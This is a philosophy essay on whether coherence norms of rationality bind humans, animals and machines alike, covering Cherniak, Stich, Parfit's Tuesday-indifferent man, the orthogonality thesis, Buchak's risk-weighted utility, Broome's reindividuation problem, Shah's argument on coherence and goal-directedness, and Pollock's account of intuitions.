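Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) begins with a Sherlock Holmes story. To find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this from what the opponent wanted and believed. Cherniak thinks a theory of belief should allow such predictions.

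If having beliefs took no rationality at all, and a person simply believed whatever she would assent to, we could predict almost nothing about her behaviour from her beliefs. Holmes's opponent might believe that the house was on fire and that fire destroys photographs, want to save the photograph, and still do nothing. The same would be true if there were no limit on how much her beliefs could contradict each other, because she might also hold the opposite of any belief we relied on, and act on that instead.

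If having beliefs required drawing every useful inference and removing every contradiction, no human would have any. For example, mathematicians have long wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms they accept. They still don't know, yet nobody denies that they accept the axioms. Cherniak adds that even a creature with the resources of an entire galaxy would fail, because it would still be finite. Even trying to meet the requirement would be irrational, because a finite creature usually has more urgent things to do.

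Cherniak's own condition lies in between. An agent with beliefs and desires must attempt some, though not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given those beliefs and desires. It must therefore also draw some of the useful inferences and eliminate some of the contradictions among its beliefs. And it must refrain from enough *inappropriate* actions, since a creature that behaved at random would eventually do things that suited any beliefs we attributed to it. Cherniak claims only that these conditions are necessary, so meeting them would not be enough to show that a thermostat, for example, has beliefs.

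Extending his example about a dam shows how this works. A camper has pitched her tent below a dam. She believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. She also believes that the car key is in her jacket, and that her brother has the jacket. She wants to stay alive.

| Conclusion open to her | Useful now? | Feasible for her? | Does she draw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam will break | Yes | Yes | Yes |
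| She should leave the valley | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her brother has the car key | Yes | Yes | No, she searches her own tent |
| It is raining and it is raining | No | Yes | No |
| Goldbach's conjecture, if it follows from axioms she accepts | No | No | No |

She draws only two of the five conclusions, but she clearly has beliefs. Her mistake about the key is easy to understand if she thought about the key while packing and about the jacket while lending it, and never put the two beliefs together. Cherniak thinks it is worse to fail to connect beliefs that you are considering at the same moment. If you are thinking both that playing the trumpet will anger the landlord and that you are playing it, it would be very strange not to conclude that he will be angry.

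Suppose the camper says the dam will break if it rains, says it is raining, and goes on reading in her tent, though she still wants to live. Suppose also that none of her other apparent beliefs ever leads her to a conclusion or an action. Cherniak would deny that she has these beliefs. No single inference in the list need be decisive, and there is no exact number she must draw to have beliefs.

Cherniak accuses Davidson of confusing this modest condition with a demand for perfect coherence. Davidson had written that interpreting people commits us to finding in them "a large degree of rationality and consistency". But he also doubted that we could say clearly what would convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a* at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways best explained by inconsistent preferences. He seems right that requiring a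 large degree of coherence does not rule out one set of circular preferences. His charge fits Davidson's later essays on irrationality less well.

### Minds unlike our own

Stephen Stich doubts that we compare people with a rational ideal when we attribute beliefs to them. His essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), from the early 1980s and later reprinted, describes a boy who gives the wrong change at a lemonade stand. We assume that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat us. The essay also describes Otto, a factory employee who has memorized the instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashes. Otto says that he remembered the instruction and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. In his case, we do look for a hidden belief or motive.

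Neither the boy nor Otto is perfectly rational. On Stich's account, they differ because we can easily imagine making the boy's mistake but not Otto's. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean roughly that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "It is raining." How similar the states are depends partly on whether she would draw the inferences we would. We therefore measure others against ourselves, a habit Stich calls "Protagorean parochialism" after Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things.

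Stich presents this as a description of ordinary practice, but it is also a problem for anyone who uses interpretation as a test for having a mind. An alien might prove hard theorems at a glance but take days to work out that a dam will break. If enough of its thinking were like this, we could not comfortably say what it believed. We might then conclude that it had no mind, although we would have shown only that we couldn't interpret it.

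Dennett can reply that the patterns we describe in terms of belief and desire exist whether or not anyone notices them. He imagines Martians who predict human behaviour from physics alone. They can foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares, but they may miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The alien's behaviour could also form a rational pattern that we had failed to see. This is a good answer if we know what makes a pattern rational for a creature so unlike us, but Stich doubts that we do. Even when a fly passes a frog, it is unclear whether the frog should believe that there is an insect, that there is food, or only that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty.

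Davidson can give a more radical answer, because he denies that we have any idea of belief beyond what the best interpretation would reveal. On his view, something that nobody could ever interpret would have no mind. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* finds a persistent bias in his work, a confidence that the mental is open to interpretation. The alien calls that confidence into question, so Davidson cannot just rely on it here. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, attacks the same assumption by describing conceivable mental modules, or specialized parts of a mind, that are highly irrational. Such a module would be a problem for anyone who thinks that interpreters must always find their subject largely rational, though the person it belongs to might still be coherent overall.

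Cherniak's condition is less parochial, because its standard depends on the creature's psychology. We expect the creature to make more of the inferences that are easy for it, and we take account of how its memory works. If we knew that the alien found "if" sentences extremely hard, its slowness about the dam would count for little. But we cannot discover which inferences it finds hard without some idea of what it believes, and we may never have one. Cherniak also leaves open whether there are some obvious inferences that every believer must be able to make. If there are, requiring the alien to make them would not be mere prejudice in favour of our own kind. Otherwise, our failure to interpret something very unlike us is only weak evidence that it has no mind.

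### Can one standard be both a threshold and an ideal?

The comparison with chess in the opening section left open whether coherence norms bind every agent. The idea that attitudes require coherence may offer a way to settle this. If being coherent is part of having beliefs and aims, then coherence seems to be a standard for anything that has them, whether human or machine. The same standard would then set both the threshold for being an agent and the ideal that agents fall short of.

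The camper's case shows why a single requirement cannot determine both whether someone has beliefs and whether she is rational. If the requirement is perfect coherence, the camper has no beliefs, because she failed to work out where the key is, and no believer could ever be irrational. If it is Cherniak's minimum, she meets it, and we have nothing to criticize her for, although she clearly should have worked out that her brother had the key. Cherniak therefore uses two requirements. She must draw *some* of the inferences that seem useful to her to have beliefs at all, and *all* the useful inferences that are feasible for her to be rational in practice.

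In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett objected to setting any such minimum. He compared it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves would count as legal. But whether a move is legal is a separate question from whether two people are playing chess. Beginners who castle out of check without noticing break a rule but are still playing chess. If nearly all their moves were illegal, they would just be moving pieces around. Likewise, Cherniak's minimum only determines whether the camper has beliefs at all, so it doesn't excuse her mistake.

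Once we separate the two requirements, the threshold no longer explains why agents should meet the ideal. A person must use many words correctly to be speaking Finnish at all, but it doesn't follow that she ought to speak it perfectly. Anyone who thinks the camper ought to draw the remaining useful inferences needs a further reason, such as that they would help her survive. Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, makes a related complaint about Davidson's phrase "the constitutive ideal of rationality". One can understand this ideal in very different ways, and Jackman argues that Davidson's case against identifying types of mental event with types of physical event is plausible only if we confuse two of them.

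The threshold and the ideal do not lie on a single scale running from no inferences to all of them. A camper trying to draw every possible inference would still be deriving trivial ones, such as "it is raining and it is raining", when the water arrived. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, responds to Cherniak by distinguishing idealizations that simplify only in quantity, and reversibly, from degenerate ones that cannot be reversed. A frictionless surface is a harmless idealization because real surfaces come closer to it as we polish them. The ideal of drawing every inference looks more like a degenerate one, since a finite agent would eventually do worse if it kept drawing more inferences. What an agent ought to infer depends on its abilities and aims, so the ideal may differ between a person and a robot even if both have beliefs.

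Suppose the planning robot meets any other conditions for having beliefs. If it normally schedules the lift but forgets one day, it has made a mistake by a standard that applies to it. But if it never acts on its entry about the lift, or on any of its other entries, we lose our grounds for saying that it believes any of them. So more incoherence doesn't always make a system more irrational, because eventually there are no beliefs left to criticize. There may be no sharp point at which this happens. Dennett thinks that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there is sometimes no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe. If he is right, then for some machines it may also be neither true nor false that they are irrational.

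## Which aims, beliefs and attitudes to risk does coherence permit?

If we know only that an agent meets every coherence norm, we know very little about what it wants or believes, or how much risk it will take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the norms on preference as a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside questions about which values and beliefs are appropriate. Philosophers call a theory of rationality permissive if it allows many different aims, beliefs or attitudes to risk. The more permissive the coherence norms are, the easier it is to believe that they apply to humans, animals and machines alike, since these agents need not all want the same things. But a norm has to rule something out, and John Broome has argued that transitivity rules out almost nothing unless we combine it with a view about what is worth caring about.

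### Eccentric aims

David Hume wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. On his view, we can use reason to correct a desire that rests on a false belief or to see that we have chosen the wrong means, but not to rank our ends. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold that no preference can be irrational, from moderate Humeans, who hold this only of single preferences. Moderate Humeans think some patterns of preference are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision theory as most textbooks present it fits the moderate view.

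The fact that coherence permits an aim does not count in the aim's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If she doesn't intend to use a cleaver, she is incoherent. Forming that intention would remove the incoherence, but Darwall denies that she therefore has any reason to use a cleaver.

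Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described a man with much odder concerns. He cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. At any moment, his preferences form a consistent ranking. Parfit thought the man was clearly irrational, and concluded that rational preference requires more than consistency.

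Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper whose subtitle refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics". According to Richard Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules a painful operation for the next day to avoid a lesser pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so we may be objecting to what Monday's man does to Tuesday's man rather than to an irrational preference.

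In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. He becomes detached from pain once a week, perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. If we imagine Indy in detail, he seems strange but no longer obviously mistaken.

Chappell thinks that this changes the example too much. If Indy sat in a dungeon with no way to tell the date, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So he seems to care about suffering, and pain doesn't make him suffer on Tuesdays. Chappell proposes a choice in which the day doesn't affect how the experiences feel. A machine will give Indy either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. On Tuesday, it would first convince him that it is Wednesday so that he doesn't detach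 himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell finds him as irrational as Parfit's original man.

Chappell seems right that Indy is a poor test of whether the day itself could matter. But an agent who chose the intense suffering on Tuesday could still be coherent. Chappell's verdict on him rests on the intuition that the name of a day can't make suffering unimportant, which is a judgement about substantive rationality. Someone who shares Street's view that what matters to an agent depends on its own values could accept everything Chappell says about Indy without sharing this intuition. Neither side can use a coherence norm to show that the agent who chose Tuesday is wrong.

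### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also refers to Parfit's man in his work on artificial intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

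Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He notes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted above all to become much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside the agent.

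Armstrong's main argument starts with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and maximizes whatever reward signal it is given, so it would work equally well for any goal we can measure. This agent could not exist in our universe, but we can imagine asking it to design a more modest agent that could exist and would serve the same goal. If it would succeed, then a real-world agent with that goal is possible. So anyone who thinks that some goal is incompatible with intelligence must hold that even this designer would fail. They must also hold that human beings would fail to build an agent with that goal even if they had a million years and a powerful being threatened to destroy them if they failed. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

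He is more cautious about the agents we could actually build, arguing only that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on their final goals. One reason is that humans have an enormous range of goals. He thinks that if we can build machines as capable as humans, we can probably build one with any goal that some human has had.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* objects that a fully rational agent would correct strange aims. The essay assumes that there are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, and argues that a machine vastly more intelligent than any human would presumably discover them, just as it would discover facts about mathematics. It would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and that pleasure is worth pursuing while paperclips are not. We can imagine a genius who is wrong only about evolution, but we wouldn't expect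 such an isolated error from a machine that was good at reasoning in general. The essay ends with a credence of about 0.5 in the orthogonality thesis.

One commenter on the essay replies that intelligence helps with avoiding incoherence and weighing evidence, but does not guarantee good starting points. The commenter compares the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each fully coherent. In this picture, reasoning moves a thinker towards some centre, but nothing shows which centre is true. The essay's author disagrees, and thinks reasoning can also let us grasp truths that were not implicit in what we already believed.

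The comparison with evolution supports the objection less than it seems to. A genius who denied evolution would probably have many beliefs about fossils and DNA that were hard to reconcile with the denial, but a machine that wanted only paperclips would have no other aims that could conflict with this one.

However, a coherence norm might help the objection in another way. Suppose the machine discovered that it ought to stop making paperclips. If it still intended to make them, it would be akratic, and so incoherent on most accounts. If it also had to respect the evidence that led to the discovery, it could not escape by dropping the belief and would have to change its aim. This argument works only for a machine that has beliefs about what it ought to do, and not for one that has beliefs only about what leads to more paperclips. Even a slightly akratic machine might still be extremely efficient.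 Armstrong needs only the possibility of such machines, so the objection does not refute him, though it might make us less confident about which machines are likely.

### How many responses does the evidence allow?

Coherence leaves room for eccentric beliefs as well as eccentric aims, even though beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence. Suppose three people have watched a machine release ten balls, nine red and one black. They can make different predictions about the next ball and all be coherent.

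| Observer | What she or he assumed beforehand | Credence that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | Every long-run proportion of red balls is equally likely | (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83 |
| Carl | Each ball has an even chance of being red, whatever came before | 0.5 |
| Dora | The machine started with ten red and ten black balls and releases them at random | 0.1, since one red and nine black remain |

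All three can have credences that obey the axioms of probability and update them by conditionalization, the rule from the opening section. Dora's prediction is sensible if she filled the machine herself. If she knew nothing about it, her initial certainty was groundless but not incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a baseball fan who overestimates the strength of her evidence that the Orioles will win. Her belief is poorly supported, but unless she realizes this, it doesn't conflict with anything else she thinks. Epistemologists now widely reject the view that coherence is all there is to rational belief.

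They disagree about how much freedom remains once we take evidence into account. Roger White argued in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) that a body of evidence never permits more than one response. Suppose the evidence in a trial permitted you to believe either that the defendant was guilty or that he was innocent. Instead of thinking about the evidence, you could take a pill that gave you one of the two beliefs at random, and whichever you got would be rational. This is obviously a bad way to find out whether he did it. And if you already have one of the beliefs, it is hard to see why you should think it true when the opposite belief would be just as rational.

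In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield replied that people can rationally assess evidence by different standards. For instance, one juror may give more weight than another to an explanation's simplicity. A juror who trusts her own standards expects them to lead her to the truth more often than a random pill would, so she has a good reason not to take the pill. White could ask why she trusts her standards over those of other jurors, if theirs are rational too. The juror can only answer by using her own standards, but it is not clear that anyone could do better, since we cannot assess standards without using some.

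In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen compares rationality to a legal system in which everything is permitted unless the law expressly forbids it, rather than one in which everything is forbidden unless the law expressly permits it. He thinks we may rationally believe anything that we are not rationally compelled to disbelieve. For him, evidence alone doesn't pick out a single correct opinion.

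If White is wrong, coherence can rule out combinations of credences that the evidence alone can't. In the encyclopedia's example from earlier, the evidence permits two pairs of credences in a claim and its negation, 0.6 with 0.4 and 0.61 with 0.39, and only coherence forbids combining 0.61 with 0.4. If White is right, at most one pair fits the evidence, so anyone who mixes the two has at least one credence that goes against the evidence.

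The dispute therefore matters to Kiesewetter and Lord, who hold that incoherent agents have always failed to respond to some reason. They can defend their view by agreeing with White or by saying, as Lord has suggested, that adopting one credence changes which other credences you have reason to adopt. Lord says something similar about intentions. If your reasons allow you to go to the supermarket but don't require it, they presumably don't require you to get on your bike either. But once you intend to go and know that you need the bike, you may have a reason to get on it that you lacked before.

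None of these philosophers needs to approve of Dora. Schoenfield can say that some standards are rational and others are not, and that it is irrational to be certain about a machine you have never seen before. But she cannot make this distinction using coherence alone. This matters for agents that differ from us more than two jurors differ from each other. We could build a machine with Dora's assumptions, and it would be just as coherent as one with Asha's. To call its predictions irrational, we would need a further standard for starting assumptions and a reason to think that this standard applied to the machine.

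### Attitudes to risk

An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that always maximizes expected utility can still be cautious about money. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000. If £100 has a utility of 1 for her and £1,000 has a utility of only 4, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8, so she is right to take the £100.

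Economists usually explain caution by supposing that each extra pound is worth less to a person than the one before. Schwarz finds this strange as a general account, because someone might value every pound equally and still hate taking risks, or value each extra pound less and still love the thrill of gambling.

The French economist Maurice Allais found choices that no such account can explain. Imagine you hold a random ticket in a lottery with 100 tickets. You choose between A and B, and then, in a separate lottery, between C and D. The amounts are in dollars.

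| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also choose D over C, because the chance of winning is small in either case (10% against 11%) and D offers a much bigger prize. Each choice seems reasonable, but no one who maximizes expected utility can make both. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Preferring A to B means that

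$$u_1 > 0.10u_5 + 0.89u_1 + 0.01u_0, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11u_1 > 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0$$

Preferring D to C means that

$$0.10u_5 + 0.90u_0 > 0.11u_1 + 0.89u_0, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0 > 0.11u_1$$

These contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. The table shows why. A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

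Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that both choices can be rational. On her theory, agents have an attitude to risk as well as utilities and credences. We can think of a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus some chances of improving on it. An expected-utility maximizer gives a 10% chance of an improvement exactly 10% of the improvement's value. Buchak lets agents replace each probability $p$ with a weight $r(p)$. If $p_1$ is the probability of getting at least 1 million and $p_5$ is the probability of getting 5 million, a gamble's value is

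$$u_0 + r(p_1)(u_1 - u_0) + r(p_5)(u_5 - u_1)$$

The function $r$ must run from 0 to 1 and never fall as $p$ rises. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have $r(p) = p^2$, so that a 10% chance of an improvement counts for only 1% of the improvement's value. Suppose the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

| Option | Expected utility | Value when $r(p) = p^2$ |
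|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |

The cautious agent prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. With the same utilities, an expected-utility maximizer would choose B and D.

The main objection to Buchak's theory concerns sequences of choices. Suppose that before the agent chooses between A and B, someone offers to tell it whether it has one of the first eleven tickets. If it doesn't, it will get a million whatever it chooses. If it does, it will choose between a million for certain, worth 1, and a ten in eleven chance of 5 million, worth $(10/11)^2 \times 2$, or about 1.65, so it will gamble. But before hearing anything, it prefers the plan of never gambling, which amounts to A, to the plan of gambling if it has one of those eleven tickets, which amounts to B.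 If it can foresee what it will do, it should refuse the information, and would even pay not to hear it. If its utility is proportional to money up to a million, it would give up almost 9,900 dollars of its certain million.

An expected-utility maximizer would never pay to avoid information in this kind of case, because it prefers the gamble after the news only if it already preferred the plan of gambling. Buchak accepts that cautious agents may rationally decline free information. This is less strange if the agent cares about the riskiness of its whole plan, since hearing the news would lead it into a riskier one. The agent could also listen, stick to its original plan and take the million. The objection shows that planning is harder for cautious agents than for expected-utility maximizers. It doesn't show that cautious agents are incoherent unless coherence requires an agent's preferences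 to fit together over time as well as at each moment. Norms of that kind are controversial even for beliefs.

### What counts as the same outcome?

One can also defend the usual choices in Allais's example without giving up expected utility. If you choose B and draw ticket 1, you get nothing when you could have had a million for certain, and you will probably be furious with yourself. If you choose D and draw ticket 1, you get nothing, but you probably would have got nothing anyway. Schwarz suggests that we should then describe these as two different outcomes, the first of which includes a lot more frustration.

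But with the utilities above, an expected-utility maximizer prefers A to B only if the frustrating outcome is worth less than −9. So if frustration explains your choice of A, you must think that getting nothing in this way is more than nine times as bad as getting a million dollars is good. Some people who choose A may feel that way, but it would be surprising if they all did.

In other cases it seems obvious that we should describe the outcomes more finely. Schwarz takes an example from the economist Mark Machina in which a mother can give a treat to her daughter Abbie, give it to her son Ben, or toss a coin to decide. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over giving it to Abbie, but she likes tossing the coin best. If the only possible outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the expected utility of tossing the coin is halfway between those of the other two options,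 so it can't be the highest. But the mother wants to be fair, which isn't irrational. If we distinguish getting the treat after a fair toss from getting it because the mother chose that child, tossing the coin can have the highest expected utility.

Broome saw that this move can be used too freely. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he imagines a traveller who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. This looks like a circle. The traveller can reply that there are really two ways of staying at home, and that only one of them involves turning down the mountains. His ranking is then as follows, from best to worst:

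1. staying at home when the alternative was Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering

The traveller's explanation makes sense, but anyone else with circular preferences could say something similar. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea could say that tea instead of coffee is a different outcome from tea instead of juice. If we always accept such explanations, nobody can violate transitivity.

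Broome concludes that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Perhaps cowardice is such a difference, while the mere fact that juice was the other drink on offer is not. Rationality would then require us to be indifferent between some outcomes, such as the two ways of having tea. But this would make some preferences irrational on their own, which moderate Humeans say is impossible. They must either give up their Humean view or accept that transitivity forbids nothing, which would make them extreme Humeans.

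Parfit's man would also become incoherent under the same limit on which differences can justify a preference. He prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and mild pain on Thursday to agony on Friday. If the day of the week cannot justify a preference, we have to leave it out when we describe his options. He then prefers agony to mild pain and also mild pain to agony, which is inconsistent.

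*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends moderate Humeans against Broome. According to the paper, decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. The description should include cowardice if the traveller really does care about it. If the tea-drinker doesn't really care what else was on offer, the description should leave that out, and her preferences are circular after all. What the agent in fact cares about limits what the description can include, so we need not say what the agent ought to care about.

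This seems a reasonable defence, but it requires us to find out what an agent cares about, and choices alone may not show this. Nobody can offer the traveller a choice between staying at home having turned down only Rome and staying at home having turned down only the mountains, because if both trips were available, he would turn down both by staying at home. So his choices can't directly show that he prefers one way of staying at home to the other, though with people we can usually ask.

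### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general version of the point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Suppose we know exactly what an agent would do after any possible sequence of events, or history. We can then define a utility function that gives 1 point for each action that the agent would in fact take and 0 for any other:

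$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent scores a point at every step, and any agent that behaved differently would score less. So whatever the agent does, it maximizes this function. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. The tea-drinker could pay a penny for each swap, from juice to coffee to tea and back to juice, and she would also maximize her function, because she scores a point for each swap. We couldn't say that the money pump had left her worse off by her own standards.

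Shah criticizes the argument that a highly intelligent machine would be dangerous because it would be coherent, would therefore maximize expected utility, and would therefore pursue some goal with great determination. The last step doesn't follow, since the twitching robot also maximizes a utility function. Shah does not deny that people may build machines with goals, but he thinks we would then know about the goals from how people built the machines, not from the machines' coherence.

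If utility can depend on complete histories of the world, coherence rules out no behaviour. The theory has more content if utility depends only on the state of the world at a particular time, and not on how it got there. The tea-drinker then does badly if she prefers having more money, because she ends up with the same drink and three pence less. But Shah points out that such utility functions can't capture everything we are interested in. A snapshot of Abbie eating her treat doesn't show whether her mother tossed a coin. Her mother cares about that history, and if utility couldn't depend on it, her wish to be fair would count as incoherent.

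*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but replies that when it is *useful* to model something as maximizing expected utility, that thing will tend to look as if it has goals. Shah's function for the twitching robot isn't useful, because we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down, and we then learn nothing new from it. Dennett made much the same complaint about the lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is.

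### Which differences may an agent care about?

Suppose the planning robot from earlier chooses the lift over the ramp, the ramp over the stairs, and the stairs over the lift. Its engineer says these choices aren't really circular, because when the ramp is closed, people with trolleys crowd into the lift, and the robot avoids crowded lifts. The engineer can check this by closing the ramp at night, when the robot can see that the lift is empty. If the robot then takes the lift, it was avoiding the crowd, and its choices aren't circular. If it still takes the stairs, and nothing in its program responds to crowds or to anything else that differs between the cases, the engineer's explanation is false.

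This test doesn't depend on what people care about. It could also reveal concerns we would never have thought of. For instance, a robot that ignored damage that would happen on a Tuesday might seem as eccentric as Parfit's man, until we learned that mechanics replaced all its parts every Tuesday night. Its further aims would then explain why the day mattered. The defence of moderate Humeans against Broome therefore works for machines at least as well as for people, and perhaps better, since engineers can run the same machine again with one detail changed.

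The test also explains what is wrong with Shah's function as a description of what an agent wants. The function is built from a list of actions, so it gives us no reason to expect anything about situations not on the list. A traveller who cares about cowardice should show it in other situations, perhaps by refusing to back out of a difficult conversation. If we attribute a concern to an agent only when it helps us predict what the agent will do in new cases, many redescriptions will fail, and transitivity will again rule out some patterns of choice. Some cases will be unclear because an agent's concerns may be complicated and we may not have seen enough of its behaviour, just as it is sometimes unclear what an agent believes.

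But some agents would pass the test with concerns that seem pointless to us. We could build a machine that kept track of which drinks were on offer and preferred, for no further reason, to have tea when it could have had coffee. It would apply this preference reliably in new cases, and we could find the part of its program responsible. Under Broome's principle, we would ignore the difference in what else was on offer, and the machine's preferences would then be circular. But to apply the principle, we would have to judge that this difference could not be worth caring about for its own sake, and we could not settle that by examining the machine's program. We could rely on our own sense of what matters, as Parfit did with Tuesdays, but we would then need to explain why we should judge a machine with such different concerns by that standard.

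## Are the norms tied to the way human beings think?

Parfit and Chappell both relied on intuition when they judged that the name of a day can't make pain unimportant. But their intuitions are human, and it isn't obvious that they are a guide to how a machine should think. In *Rational Cognition*, an undated book draft, the philosopher John Pollock tries to explain what such intuitions are and how far we can trust them. Pollock also built an artificial reasoner, OSCAR, to test his theories. He distinguishes human rationality, the norms built into human thinking, from generic rationality, the norms that any agent solving the same design problem would share.

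### A grammar of thought

Competent speakers of English can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they can't state the rule it breaks. Linguists use these judgements as data to describe competence, which is what speakers know how to do, rather than performance, which is what they actually say, including every "um" and unfinished sentence. Pollock thinks philosophers do the same for reasoning. On his view, we know how to think in roughly the way we know how to ride a bicycle, and the norms of human rationality describe this knowledge. He thinks much of it is probably innate.

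Pollock argues that the norms guide our thinking automatically, without our consulting them. Suppose one norm permits you to believe that a thing is red if it looks red to you. To apply it like a rule in a manual, you would first need justified beliefs that this is one of your norms and that the thing does look red to you. You would need other norms to reach those beliefs, and so on for ever. The automatic guidance isn't perfect, just as an expert golfer sometimes swings badly. But the golfer can often feel that the swing is wrong before seeing where the ball goes, and Pollock thinks that through philosophical intuitions we similarly notice when a piece of reasoning departs from the way we know how to reason.

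This explains why someone who sees pink elephants may be ill or drunk without being irrational. We can't monitor how our brains process what we see, so Pollock thinks there is no point in saying that norms govern that processing. But his account makes the norms of human rationality depend on contingent facts about our psychology. You may be able to recognize by intuition that you have departed from your usual way of reasoning, but not whether that way is any good. Feelgood, Fink's character who avoids contradictions only because they irritate her, also has a reliable signal of this kind.

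### Could an experiment show that we can't reason?

Four cards lie on a table, each with a colour on one side and a suit on the other. The visible sides show red, black, a spade and a diamond. You have to say which cards you must turn over to find out whether all the red cards are diamonds. Most people choose the red card and the diamond. But the diamond can't refute the claim, whatever colour is on its other side, while the spade refutes it if its other side is red. The right answer is therefore the red card and the spade. (Pollock explains this correctly and then, in the next sentence, gives the answer as the red card and the diamond.)

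In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) describes a similar experiment in which only five of 128 university students answered correctly. Pollock replies that these are performance errors. People see their mistake once someone explains it, and he thinks they couldn't do so unless they already knew how to solve the problem.

Some of the evidence in Stich's essay is awkward for this reply. When experimenters uncovered a card that subjects had said they didn't need to see, many agreed that it made the rule they were testing false, yet still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it. A longer explanation might have persuaded them, but the more teaching people need, the harder it is to tell whether the teacher has drawn out an ability they already had or given them a new one. Subjects did far better when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, with 22 of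 24 answering correctly. So they could solve a problem of this form, though perhaps only because they were familiar with rules about postage.

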